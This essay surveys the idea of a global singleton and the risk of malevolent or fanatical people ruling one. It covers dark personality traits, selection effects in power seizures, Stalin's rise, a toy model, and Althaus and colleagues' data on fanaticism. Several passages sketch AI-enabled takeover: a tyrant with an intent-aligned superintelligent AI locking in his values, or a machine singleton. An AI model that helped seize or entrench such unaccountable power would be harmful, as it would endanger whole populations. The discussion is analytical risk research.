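# Malevolent and ruthless people in the formation of a global singleton

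## What a singleton is and what is meant by malevolence

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. As Bostrom defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. No singleton has ever existed. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

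Some singletons would have a person at their head, and several of the people who came closest to unlimited power in the twentieth century were extraordinarily cruel. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), the researchers David Althaus and Tobias Baumann asked what such a person might do with control of the entire planet. They worried that the contest for supreme power may favour people with narcissistic, psychopathic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits, and that such a winner could then fix the world's values for a very long time.

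A singleton is defined by its power, whatever its values. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom also counted cases with no ruler. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check that others comply, holdouts benefit from joining, and the code may spread until it governs all of world society. Bostrom wrote that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral", and he thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that every party would prefer to avoid.

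A ruler's character therefore matters only in singletons where one person or a small circle holds the top position. It matters a great deal there because a singleton has no neighbours. When a state is badly governed today, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign inventions spread into it, and reformers can use a more successful neighbouring society as a model. Bostrom pointed out that none of these processes would affect a bad singleton.

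### Suffering risk and lock-in

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed. It is usually described as suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", a phrase from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which Althaus wrote with Lukas Gloor. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni compares this scale with factory farming, which by 2020 killed about 70 billion land animals a year. An s-risk would have to far exceed that, so most scenarios assume a civilisation that has spread into space or runs enormous numbers of minds on computers (philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer). DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by cause. Agential ones come from someone who intends the harm, incidental ones are by-products of some large project, and natural ones arise without anyone's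 intervention. A cruel world ruler is the obvious example of an agential cause, but an indifferent ruler could bring about an incidental s-risk. DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

Lock-in is a state in which values or power structures become practically impossible to change. DiGiovanni explains it using the idea of a persistent state, a condition of the world that lasts for a very long time and perhaps for ever. A world republic that revised its laws and values at every election would be a singleton without lock-in. Lock-in could also occur without a singleton if settlers spread through space before humanity had thought its values through, and the distances between their civilisations then left them unable to coordinate. The dangerous combination is a singleton that uses its power to keep itself and its aims as they are. Bostrom thought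 that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton "perpetually stable". Althaus and Baumann asked their readers to picture Hitler or Stalin with an advanced AI system aligned to their wishes and a way of uploading their minds to computers, so that death would not end their rule.

### The dark traits and their common core

*What is malevolence?*, which surveys the psychological research, defines malevolence broadly as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, other people's well-being. This definition covers both people who want others to suffer and people who are indifferent to others' suffering. Psychologists mostly study the tendency through four personality traits. Narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy make up the dark triad, and adding sadism makes the dark tetrad.

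Narcissism involves an inflated sense of one's own importance, entitlement and a hunger for admiration. Dictators who spend their country's resources on a personality cult behave this way. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive for one's own ends, without caring whether it is moral. An official might show it by collecting damaging information about colleagues in case it proves useful later. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness, and often with impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. An example is a leader who has an old comrade shot and feels nothing afterwards. Sadism is enjoyment of other people's suffering, whether one causes it or only watches. After the failed attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. The claim that he "loved the film" and had it shown repeatedly comes from Albert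 Speer, his armaments minister.

These traits tend to occur together, and in 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that they are all expressions of a single underlying disposition, the dark factor of personality, or D. The idea resembles the general factor of intelligence that psychologists use to explain people's scores on different mental tests. D is the tendency to maximise one's own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", together with beliefs that justify doing so. Utility here includes money, status, pleasure and a feeling of superiority, and disutility is anything that leaves other people worse off. The justifying beliefs vary from person to person, and include the belief that one is entitled to more than others and the belief that the world is a competitive jungle. A swindler fits the definition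 if he gains at his victims' expense and tells himself that anyone stupid enough to be cheated deserves it.

Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, turned the idea into a questionnaire. They took about 180 statements from existing scales for twelve dark traits, gave them to samples totalling more than 165,000 people, and kept the 70 that best indicated D. They also made shorter versions with 35 and 16 statements. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. To compare scores with behaviour, the researchers had one group make choices, for a bonus of at most four pounds, that showed how far they put themselves before others. This group also did a similar task designed to detect sadism. Another group had the chance to cheat to avoid a boring search task. People with higher scores tended to make more selfish, sadistic and dishonest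 choices. The questionnaire evidently measures something that affects conduct, but the stakes in these tests were far smaller than those a head of state faces.

Not every psychologist accepts that D is a new discovery. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* reports that some argue low scores on Honesty-Humility or Agreeableness, two dimensions in established models of personality, explain the common core better. *What is malevolence?* adds that D does not fully capture any individual trait. This is a serious limitation for an argument about rulers, because a high D score could belong to someone who enjoys cruelty or someone who barely notices it.

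The traits also overlap less than popular accounts suggest. The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, written for the general public, states that a person who scores highly on narcissism will "typically" score highly on psychopathy and sadism too. *Beyond the Pale*, a study of attitudes to quarantine rules, reports correlations of 0.25 to 0.50 between the dark triad traits. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so any two of the three traits share between about 6% and 25%. Learning that a candidate for office is a narcissist therefore gives some reason, though not a very strong one, to suspect psychopathy as well.

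All of these traits are matters of degree. Most people flatter a superior now and then, or enjoy a political opponent's minor embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people with clear signs of highly elevated traits, though any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. For example, in one survey of American adults, the share with narcissistic personality disorder was 6.2% or 1.0%, depending on how strictly researchers tied the symptoms to distress or impairment.

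For this reason a high score is not a diagnosis. The dark-triad scales measure sub-clinical narcissism and psychopathy, which people can have without any disorder. Hilbig et al. (2020) did find a strong correspondence between dark traits and the disorders that involve harm to others when they looked at the traits through D. But clinicians usually see people because something has gone wrong, often a crime or a breakdown in ordinary life, so they may never see someone who is able and self-controlled. The features of psychopathy, for example, fall into two groups, which *On the (number of) aversive traits* calls meanness and disinhibition. Althaus and Baumann think that people with the cold and manipulative features but without the impulsive ones are probably more dangerous than people with both. Such people can plan and wait, so findings from prisons and clinics may be a poor guide to them.

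People with dark traits can still sincerely believe in a cause. Stalin, who probably had several of these traits to a high degree, repeatedly risked imprisonment and death for communism.

### The ruthless, the sadistic and the punitive ruler

What a ruler with such traits would do depends on why he harms people. Moshagen and his colleagues suggest that a person high in D might hardly notice the harm, as in psychopathy, notice it without caring, as in Machiavellianism, or gain something from the harm itself, as in sadism. In a ruler, the first two are much the same, and both can be called ruthlessness, meaning a readiness to harm others when it serves one's aims, without wanting the harm for its own sake. A sadistic ruler does want the harm itself. According to experiments cited in *What is malevolence?*, sadistic people care that the victim really suffers, and a convincing pretence does not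 satisfy them.

A punitive ruler thinks wrongdoers ought to suffer. Retributivism is the philosophical term for the view that their suffering is good in itself, apart from any deterrence or reform. It is a moral position, not a personality trait, so a person with ordinary scores on every scale of dark traits could hold it, perhaps as part of an ideology. The corresponding trait is vengefulness, a disposition to return harm for a perceived wrong. Vengefulness differs from spite, which is a willingness to accept a loss in order to harm others and needs no moral justification.

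Suppose that a world ruler has defeated all opposition. The last ten thousand rebels are disarmed in a prison camp, nobody outside would fight for them, and no future revolt could succeed, so their treatment deters no one. If the camp is expensive to run, a ruthless ruler may release the prisoners, put them to work, or have them killed, whichever is cheapest, but he has no use for torture because he no longer gains anything from it. A sadistic ruler keeps the camp open because he enjoys the prisoners' suffering, and when they are dead he will want other victims, guilty or not. A punitive ruler carries out the rebels' sentences. He would free a prisoner who turned out to be innocent, which the sadist has no reason to do, and he would refuse a ransom that the ruthless ruler would accept. He stops when he judges that the rebels have been punished enough. If he thinks no punishment could be enough,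 he never stops, and with the technology to keep his prisoners alive indefinitely he might be the worst of the three.

Real people mix these motives, which are hard to tell apart while a ruler still has enemies. The executions that followed the 1944 attempt on Hitler's life were revenge, a warning to other officers against a coup and, if Speer remembered correctly, a source of pleasure for Hitler. Each motive would have been enough on its own. Nearly everything historians know about tyrants concerns people who faced rivals or believed they did, so it is weak evidence about a ruler who faced none.

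Althaus and Baumann saw a correlation between the malevolence of autocratic leaders and the harm that occurred under them, but allowed that political instability or extremist ideology might explain the atrocities better. They also noted a bias in the correlation, since historians may look harder for signs of a dark personality in a leader already notorious for mass killing. Writers on the subject disagree about whether the struggle for supreme power selects for dark traits, whether the winner's personality matters much compared with his ideology and the institutions around him, and whether a ruler whom nobody could threaten would still have any reason to be cruel.

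## The view that seizures of power favour ruthless people

If a country chose its ruler by lottery, the chance of getting a callous or sadistic one would equal the share of such people in the population. Althaus and Baumann say the same of hereditary monarchy. They suspect that a fierce struggle for power is more likely to produce such a ruler, because ruthless people have advantages in it. This would be a selection effect, meaning that the way rulers gain power makes them differ from the population they came from.

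The argument applies above all to power seizures, in which someone takes control by force, fraud or illegal means. A seizure is a plausible route to world rule because governments rarely give up their independence willingly, though a world ruler could in principle come to office by election or treaty. Althaus returned to the argument with two other co-authors in *What is malevolence?* (2024). They concede that they reason mostly from first principles, since there is little data on the traits of people in top positions.

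### Who wants power enough to risk his life for it

People with dark traits seem to want power more than others do. In a 2019 study cited by Althaus et al., Houston found that all four dark tetrad traits were associated with stronger motives to attain power, especially narcissism and psychopathy. Machiavellianism is associated with a desire for wealth, fame and a good image. Narcissists tend to see organisations in political terms, take part in office politics more readily, and believe they are good at it. The evidence on sadism is weaker. Early studies linked it with a desire for dominance, but sadists also tend to have the other dark traits, which may explain the link.

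The Polish psychologist Andrzej Łobaczewski had already suggested that political power attracts people with personality disorders. An article about his idea in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, comes with a warning that people use the word "psychopath" too freely, as though psychopaths were a separate group.

A lawless contest narrows the field further. A candidate who loses an election in a settled democracy can go back to his old job, but a failed revolutionary may be hanged, so people with only a mild wish to govern don't compete. Those who remain want power very badly, enjoy risk, or believe in a cause strongly enough to die for it. Psychopathy is associated with extreme risk-taking. The political scientist Jeff Colgan argued in 2013 that revolutionary politics selects for ambitious, ruthless and risk-tolerant leaders, and Althaus and his co-authors rely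 on his argument here. However, courage and conviction also lead people to join revolutions, and neither is a dark trait. This mechanism alone would produce unusually determined leaders, only some of whom would be cruel.

### Betrayal, purges and keeping office

Once the contest has begun, someone willing to betray and kill has more options. Suppose two officers have overthrown a government together and agreed to share power, and each commands enough soldiers to arrest the other. No court can enforce their agreement, so if one of them would never break his word, his safety depends on the other, who can keep the agreement while it suits him and strike when it no longer does. In a country with working courts, a minister who had a colleague murdered would probably go to prison, so his willingness to do it would gain him little. Althaus and Baumann therefore expect people reluctant to murder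 and betray to be at a considerable disadvantage where there is no rule of law. People who score high on the dark factor, D, are also more inclined to see life as a ruthless struggle for resources and power, and may consider options that would not occur to their rivals.

Even then, treachery makes future allies warier. The officer who arrests his partner may have to bribe or frighten people who would once have trusted him.

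Revolutionary movements often purge their own members after taking power, sometimes several times. An official who stands by a friend may be purged with him, so the people most likely to survive are those who abandon friends early, denounce them before somebody else does, and sign whatever they are told to sign. Over many purges, even a small advantage in surviving each one can add up to a large one. But ruthlessness is poor protection against someone more powerful. Stalin had two successive heads of his secret police, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, shot after they had run purges for him.

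A ruler who is willing to kill can also remove possible successors before they become dangerous. He has strong reasons to do so in a lawless state, where an autocrat who loses office may lose his life. Yet the evidence that dark traits help people keep power is thin, and Althaus and his co-authors admit that few studies address the question directly. They cite studies that connect dark traits with career success, and a link between grandiose narcissism and psychological well-being, which might help a leader withstand the strain of office.

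Some evidence points the other way, suggesting that the traits that help someone win power may also shorten his rule. In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far*, Betty Glad (2002) tried to explain why tyrants such as Stalin, Hitler and Saddam Hussein undermine themselves once in power. In a working paper on narcissism and leadership, Rosenthal observes that writers on the psychology of such leaders often trace both their rise and their downfall to the same grandiosity. Hitler held power for twelve years and lost it by attacking stronger countries. But these traits shorten a ruler's time in power only if somebody is strong enough to punish his mistakes. Foreign armies brought down both Hitler and Saddam Hussein, and the ruler of a singleton would face no foreign armies.

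### Hiding one's character

People generally dislike dark traits in others, so an ambitious person who has them benefits from hiding them. Althaus and Baumann expect the most dangerous people to understand this and to have the charm, intelligence and self-control to act on it. Many dictators posed, often successfully, as selfless visionaries working for the common good. Experienced politicians have also misjudged dictators. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Winston Churchill saw Chamberlain's mistake but said he did not think he was wrong about Stalin, and Harry Truman had the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that statesmen may say such things only to hold an alliance together.

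Some leaders don't need to lie, because they believe their own story. A narcissist who thinks that only he can save the country will sound honest when he tells people so. The cult leader Amy Carlson, for example, told her followers that she was a deity called Mother God. At least twice, once in tears in front of her followers, she admitted that she was an ordinary human. Althaus and his co-authors take these confessions as strong evidence that she was sincere the rest of the time.

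Malevolent people can hide their character more easily when the contest for power is lawless. Many people suspected that Hitler, Mao and Stalin were malevolent, but Althaus and Baumann point out that accusers risked serious reprisals and that others could dismiss an unproven accusation as slander. Each person who had suspicions might also think no one else shared them. Where courts and newspapers work, a former colleague can describe in public what a candidate did to him, and other victims may then come forward. In an underground party or a military conspiracy, almost everyone has a false name or a secret, and asking about a comrade's past arouses suspicion.

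### Hayek's argument about the worst

In *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1944) looked beyond the contender himself to the organisation that a dictator needs around him. He thought that a totalitarian state would sooner or later put ruthless people in charge, whoever had founded it. He was arguing against a comforting belief of his time, that Nazi rule was horrible only because thugs had happened to set it up, and that decent people could run the same kind of system for the good of all.

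A would-be dictator needs a large group that agrees on what it wants, and Hayek gave three reasons why the worst elements of a society are likely to form it. He thought that educated and intelligent people differ more in their tastes and values, so anyone who wants many people to agree must look to those with lower moral and intellectual standards. There are too few of these, so the leader adds docile and gullible people, who have no firm convictions and will accept a ready-made creed if they hear it loudly and often enough. He then unites his followers against an enemy, because people agree more easily on whom to hate than on anything constructive. The Nazis used the Jews for this purpose, and the Soviet leaders used the kulaks, the supposedly rich peasants.

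These three reasons concern the followers and imply little about the leader, except that he must be willing to stir up hatred. Hayek's claim about education is also doubtful. Althaus and Baumann list famous intellectuals, including George Bernard Shaw, H. G. Wells, Jean-Paul Sartre and Martin Heidegger, whose education did not stop them from praising authoritarian leaders.

Hayek's argument about promotion is stronger. A totalitarian state needs a lot of work done that everyone knows is bad in itself, such as spying, deception, intimidation and running concentration camps. People with ordinary morals will avoid these jobs or do them reluctantly, and would get little out of them, since the jobs offer hardly any pleasure except power and being obeyed. He wrote that "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". He cited the American economist Frank Knight, who thought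 that people who disliked power were about as likely to end up running such a state as a tender-hearted person was to become the whipping-master on a slave plantation.

Hayek was writing about economic planning, but his argument also applies to a military junta that opposes planning, because it would need interrogators too. The argument explains the careers of men like Heinrich Himmler and Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the Nazi police, better than it explains Hitler's, since he led his party before it controlled a state. It should therefore apply most strongly to successors, who rise through an existing regime. One exception is Nikita Khrushchev, who rose under Stalin and took part in his purges, yet did much less harm as ruler than Stalin had. Hayek expected better leaders if a dictatorship came about without violence, but he doubted that the regime would be much less intolerable in the end.

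### Stalin's rise, 1922–1929

Stalin's rise shows several of these mechanisms at work among people who knew one another well. In April 1922 the Communist Party made him General Secretary. His colleagues considered the post administrative, but it gave him great influence over appointments. He could put supporters in charge of provincial party branches, which sent delegates to the party congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, which chose the leadership.

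Lenin had a stroke in May 1922 and never fully recovered. In notes dictated that winter, he warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power and might not use it carefully enough. In January 1923 he added that Stalin was too rude, and proposed that the party find a way to remove him as general secretary. Two months later another stroke left Lenin unable to speak.

Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army in the civil war, looked like Lenin's obvious successor. Stalin joined Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev to keep him out. After Lenin died in January 1924, senior party members heard his notes read aloud. Stalin offered to resign, but Zinoviev and Kamenev still needed him against Trotsky and spoke up for him, so he stayed. Trotsky lost control of the army in January 1925. Zinoviev and Kamenev wanted to expel Trotsky from the party, but Stalin opposed them, which made him look like the moderate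 of the three.

Stalin then allied with Nikolai Bukharin, who favoured a gradual policy towards the peasants, and together they defeated Zinoviev and Kamenev at the party congress of December 1925. Zinoviev and Kamenev now made an alliance with Trotsky, whom they had helped to bring down. By then Stalin's supporters controlled most of the party machine, and in November 1927 the party expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev. Stalin sent Trotsky to Central Asia in January 1928 and out of the country a year later.

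Stalin turned on Bukharin next. When the state could not buy enough grain in the winter of 1927–28, Stalin had it taken by force, and he soon adopted a policy of rapid industrialisation much like the one he had condemned when his opponents proposed it. Bukharin protested. In the summer of 1928 he secretly visited Kamenev and told him that Stalin changed his theories depending on which rival he wanted to get rid of. By then Bukharin had already helped Stalin remove everyone who might have stopped him. Bukharin lost his seat in the Politburo, the party's highest body, in November 1929. A month later, on Stalin's fiftieth birthday, the Soviet press celebrated him as the country's undisputed leader.

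During these years Stalin won through patience, changes of alliance and an appearance of moderation. He had his main rivals killed only later, Zinoviev and Kamenev in 1936, Bukharin in 1938 and Trotsky in 1940. This fits the claim that betrayal and concealment help a contender, but it is weaker evidence that a willingness to kill does. Much of his success also came from the General Secretary's power to appoint officials, which a kinder person in the post would have had too. His rivals were not gentle either. Trotsky had put down the sailors' revolt at Kronstadt in 1921 with great bloodshed, and Zinoviev and Kamenev were willing to destroy Trotsky. Ruthlessness may have been necessary to enter this contest at all, in which case it can't by itself explain who won.

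### A toy model of repeated selection

A simple calculation, which is only a toy model and not an estimate, shows how much a repeated advantage could matter. Let r be the relative success of malevolent contenders in each round, meaning their chance of surviving it divided by the chance of everyone else. If they are twice as likely to survive, r is 2. Each round then multiplies the odds that a surviving contender is malevolent by r, so after k rounds:

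final odds = starting odds × r^k

This example assumes that 1,000 people compete and that 30 of them, or 3%, are malevolent. According to Althaus and his co-authors, 3% is roughly the share of visitors to the dark factor website whose average answer is at least 4 on the scale from 1 to 5. These visitors chose to take the test, so they are not a representative sample. In each round, half of the malevolent contenders and a quarter of the others survive. After one round, about 15 malevolent contenders and 242 others remain. After five rounds, the expected numbers are 0.94 and 0.95, so the chance that a given survivor is malevolent has risen from 3% to about 50%. If r is only 1.2 instead of 2, five rounds raise it to about 7%.

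| Relative success per round (r) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1.2 | 3.6% | 7.1% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 19% | 64% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 50% | 97% |

The result depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured for contests of this kind. A stronger desire for power affects the model differently, by changing who takes part. If malevolent people were three times as likely as others to enter, the starting odds would triple, and with r = 2 their share after five rounds would be about 75%.

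The model holds r constant. In a real struggle, r would probably fall as the field became more ruthless, because treachery works best against people who don't expect it, and few trusting people would be left by the final rounds. Stalin's contest with Zinoviev may have been like this. But r could also rise, for example if a ruthless contender gained control of the police.

The model also assumes that what a contender does to win one round has no effect on his chances in the next. But reputation carries over between rounds, so someone who has betrayed two allies may not find a third, although Stalin did. The number of rounds matters too. A general who seizes power in one night goes through a single violent round, however many promotions came before it, and a person who could seize power with AI systems instead of human followers might skip the rounds in which he had to win allies. The model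 also assumes that nobody's character changes. If power makes people crueller, rulers could be worse than the population even without selection.

### Impulsive people lose contests too

Many malevolent people are bad at gaining power. Psychopathy, especially its impulsive and antisocial side, is associated with imprisonment, psychiatric admissions and homelessness. Narcissistic personality disorder often occurs with alcoholism or depression. Narcissists can also lie about their achievements, which wins admiration at first but harms them if the lies are discovered. People tend to form worse impressions of those with strong dark traits, which should make it harder for them to gain allies. If these handicaps outweigh the advantages, r is below 1 and repeated contests for power would filter out malevolent people.

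Althaus and his co-authors accept most of this, and find it somewhat reassuring that callousness and impulsiveness tend to occur together. But they expect many malevolent people outside prisons and clinics to behave sensibly enough to get ahead. The danger would then lie mainly with the callous but self-controlled type that Althaus and Baumann had singled out. Such a person can keep his temper when insulted, and treat his allies well for as long as he needs them. Althaus and his co-authors say more research is needed on how common this type is. Some impulsiveness may even help in certain environments. As for distrust, they doubt that being liked slightly less is enough to keep someone from power, and narcissists in particular often charm people they have just met.

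This reply could make a large difference in the toy model. Suppose that 20 of the 30 malevolent contenders are impulsive and only half as likely as ordinary people to survive a round, while the other 10 are self-controlled and twice as likely to survive. In the first round, malevolent people survive at the same average rate as everyone else. After five rounds, almost all the impulsive ones are gone, but the self-controlled ones make up about a quarter of the survivors. Dark traits could therefore have little or no link to success in the general population even if selection is strong at the very top.

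Seizing power may not require an extreme score on any one trait. Diao (2024), in *Reimagining Malevolence*, recommends grouping people by their whole profile of traits, because people with only moderate levels can also be important. Someone fairly callous, fairly manipulative and very disciplined might gain more power than an extreme psychopath.

A weakness of this reply is that if the most dangerous people are the ones who avoid detection, a failure to find them in studies can't count against the theory. Althaus and Baumann quote the journalist Kaja Perina, who says that researchers are "forced to conjecture" about the really successful psychopaths, since most studies use prisoners. Historians can do somewhat better, because they can compare what a leader did over decades, including in secret, with how he appeared to the people who promoted him. To estimate r, they would also need to study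 the losing contenders, who usually leave fewer records.

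## The view that ideology matters more than personality

A ruthless person harms others when it serves his aims, so a theory about ruthless rulers has to account for their aims. Hitler's willingness to betray and kill helps explain how he beat his rivals, but one has to look at his beliefs to explain why he wanted Europe's Jews dead, since they posed no threat to his rule.

On this view, sincere conviction supplies the values behind the worst atrocities, and dark personality traits matter less. Its main statement is *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that David Althaus published with colleagues in February 2026. He had warned about malevolent rulers six years earlier and still does. Before the essay, he had named both fanatical ideologies and sadism as sources of the desire to make others suffer, in *David Althaus's Shortform*.

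### Certainty, enemies and any means necessary

Althaus and his colleagues use the term "ideological fanatics" for people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a good camp and an irredeemably evil one, and will use any means to win, including brutal violence.

The certainty usually rests on an authority that supposedly cannot err, such as a holy book, a party or a leader. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that "the Führer is always right", and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia had a slogan that their organisation could not make mistakes. Doubt then becomes treason, so evidence can hardly correct the belief. The evil camp may be a race, a class or the followers of Satan, and it tends to grow. Stalin had Trotskyists shot although they were communists too, and ISIS murdered Muslims whom it considered insufficiently pious. Empathy, custom or respect for the law keeps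 most people from violence, but a fanatic expects victory to bring paradise or a perfect society, which seems to justify any number of deaths.

The most dangerous cases require all three components. A Nazi who treated his racial theories as merely probable might change his mind. Someone without a hated enemy has no motive for mass murder, and a hateful person who rejects violence does less damage. Strong moral conviction alone is not fanaticism. Martin Luther King Jr.'s views were radical for his time, but he was open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

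Unlike most malevolent people, fanatics are willing to sacrifice themselves, as Japan's kamikaze pilots did. Many followers of fanatical movements are ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and others are careerists. A party member with mild prejudices may start repeating harsher views because doing so brings promotion, and gradually come to believe them.

Fanatical attitudes may also be more common than extreme dark traits. Althaus and his colleagues estimate that there are 500 million to 1 billion fanatics, or about 6–12% of the world's population. They relied mostly on surveys about support for religious or political violence, many of which were 10 to 20 years old, and the total depends on how strictly one defines a fanatic. Few of these people live under governments that share their fanaticism. The essay classes three authoritarian states, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan,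 as clearly fanatical, and together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output.

A power seizure may favour fanatics for some of the same reasons it favours ruthless people, and fanatics can often rely on one another's loyalty as well. Lenin, Mao and the leaders of Iran's Islamic Revolution all came to power by force. But fanaticism also leads to bad decisions, such as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and makes it hard for fanatics to keep allies who do not share their beliefs. If determined believers win power struggles, it might be partly because these struggles select for conviction, and some of the winners happen to be callous too.

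### Final aims instead of forms of government

Althaus and his colleagues look at final aims, the things people want for their own sake. Most writers on tyranny instead classify political systems, usually on a scale from liberal democracy through authoritarian rule to totalitarianism, in which the state also tries to control what people think and abolishes most of private life.

One reason for this view is that totalitarian leaders often form their aims before they take power. Hitler set out his racial theory and advocated violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took office. Lenin was calling for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. Someone who thinks that a large part of humanity is irredeemably evil will find it monstrous to give those people votes and fair trials, so he has a reason to destroy democracy wherever he can. The examples of Hitler, Lenin and Mao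 make this order of events plausible, but all three gained power. Most fanatics never do, so we can't tell from these examples how often fanatical beliefs lead to a totalitarian state.

Another reason is that better technology may make intentions more important. Deaths from infectious disease and hunger have fallen greatly since 1800, largely because people have learned how to prevent them. A civilisation with far better technology could prevent nearly all accidental suffering, and what remained would depend on what powerful people wanted. Althaus added in an online discussion that, in a world of abundance, people may argue less about practical matters such as creating jobs and more about final values. However, this reasoning doesn't apply only to fanatics, because a ruler who could prevent suffering but didn't care enough to do so would also leave a great deal of it in place.

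Fanatics may also need a state less than they once did. Until now, a small group could rarely kill millions without controlling a government. Althaus and his colleagues fear that one fanatic with a superintelligent, intent-aligned AI could do so even without a totalitarian state.

Some philosophers hope that an AI system could act on what its user would want if he knew more and thought longer. The essay tests this hope with an imaginary religious ruler who obtains such a system in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. He regards revising his beliefs as heresy, and learning the truth would force him to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. He might want the AI to spare him this and change the world to fit his beliefs. A real fanatic might change his mind given better evidence, but the example shows why a fanatical singleton could be especially prone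 to lock-in, since its ruler would see every later correction as a betrayal.

### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

To find out how much harm fanaticism has done, Althaus and his colleagues collected 116 events since 1800 in which mass violence killed more than 100,000 people. These events killed 266 million people in total, 181 million of them (68%) in the ten worst. They judged fanaticism to be a major driver of eight of the ten. The eight include the killings under Stalin and Mao, the Second World War (which they split into three entries), and the Taiping Rebellion, a holy war led by a self-proclaimed messiah in nineteenth-century China. They attribute King Leopold II's rule of the Congo mainly to greed, and the First World War mainly to competition between great powers.

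"Major driver" means only that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes, along with others such as economic collapse and power struggles. They think it was plausibly the single most important cause for just some of the eight, especially the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution.

They then sorted the deaths by type of regime and by motive, using only events with more than 500,000 deaths. These events account for 253 million of the 266 million deaths, so the percentages below use a smaller total than the figure for the ten worst does.

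| Responsible for the deaths | Deaths | Share of 253 million |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | not given | under 3% |
| Fanatical actors under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors under any regime | 40 million | 16% |

The last two rows divide the same deaths differently. They leave out about 39 million, presumably because the motives were mixed or unclear. Leaving them out makes little difference to the main result. Even if fanatics had caused none of the 13 million deaths in the smaller events, their share of the full 266 million would still be about 65%.

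The classifications matter more, and Althaus and his colleagues concede that they are not historians and that many of their choices are debatable. They chose the starting year, grouped the events and assigned the motives. If they had adjusted the death tolls for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the top ten and reduced the eight to seven. Because the records are poor for the Congo, the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt (another Chinese war), they used totals that include deaths from disease and starvation.

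They also left out famines they judged unintentional, including those of British India, with 25–30 million deaths, and Mao's Great Leap Forward, with about 30 million. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they judged that Stalin deliberately made it worse, though some historians dispute this. Adding the Indian and Chinese famines would lower the fanatical share to about 56% if the Great Leap counted as non-fanatical, or about 66% if it counted as fanatical. Restricting the list to intentional killing doesn't guarantee a result in favour of ideology, since people also kill in large numbers for land or money.

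The finding that fanaticism contributed to most of these deaths therefore looks fairly robust. But it can't settle whether ideology matters more than personality, because the tally has no category for the leader's character. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all count as fanatics, but Althaus and his colleagues believe that all three also had very high levels of dark traits, so much the same deaths would support a theory about malevolent leaders. The tally also doesn't separate ideology from government very well, since totalitarian regimes caused 138 million of the 174 million deaths attributed to fanatics. Leopold's Congo is more informative, because greed and indifference were enough to produce one of the ten worst atrocities there. The colony was run mainly for profit, and his agents cut off workers' hands as a punishment.

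A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* made a similar point about the Mongol conquests. He wrote that a magic wand against fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. He compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him, and thought large imbalances of power were the real danger. The reply was that some scholars think Genghis Khan believed he had a divine right to rule the world, although, as the critic noted, the early Mongol Empire tolerated other religions. Althaus and his colleagues also argue that a mere conqueror would be easier to bargain with and would have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. This argument fits their concern with the worst possible futures, but it does less to show that ideology caused past wars.

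### A survey about hell

Fanatics often believe that their enemies deserve to suffer, sometimes without limit. To see how common such views are, Althaus and his colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They excluded people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave no valid age, or seriously contradicted themselves, which left 1,084 for analysis. For example, they dropped anyone who said that 80% of humanity deserved an extremely happy life and 60% deserved unbearable pain forever.

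Respondents counted as "consistent and concerning" if they met three criteria. They had to agree, with at least 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish everyone evil with extreme suffering forever. They had to choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain. And they had to say that at least 1% of humanity (more than 80 million people) deserves this. In the US, the UK and Pakistan, 11–14% met all three criteria, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When the first statement was instead that the respondent would create such a system if they could, the figures were 7–11% and 16–23%.

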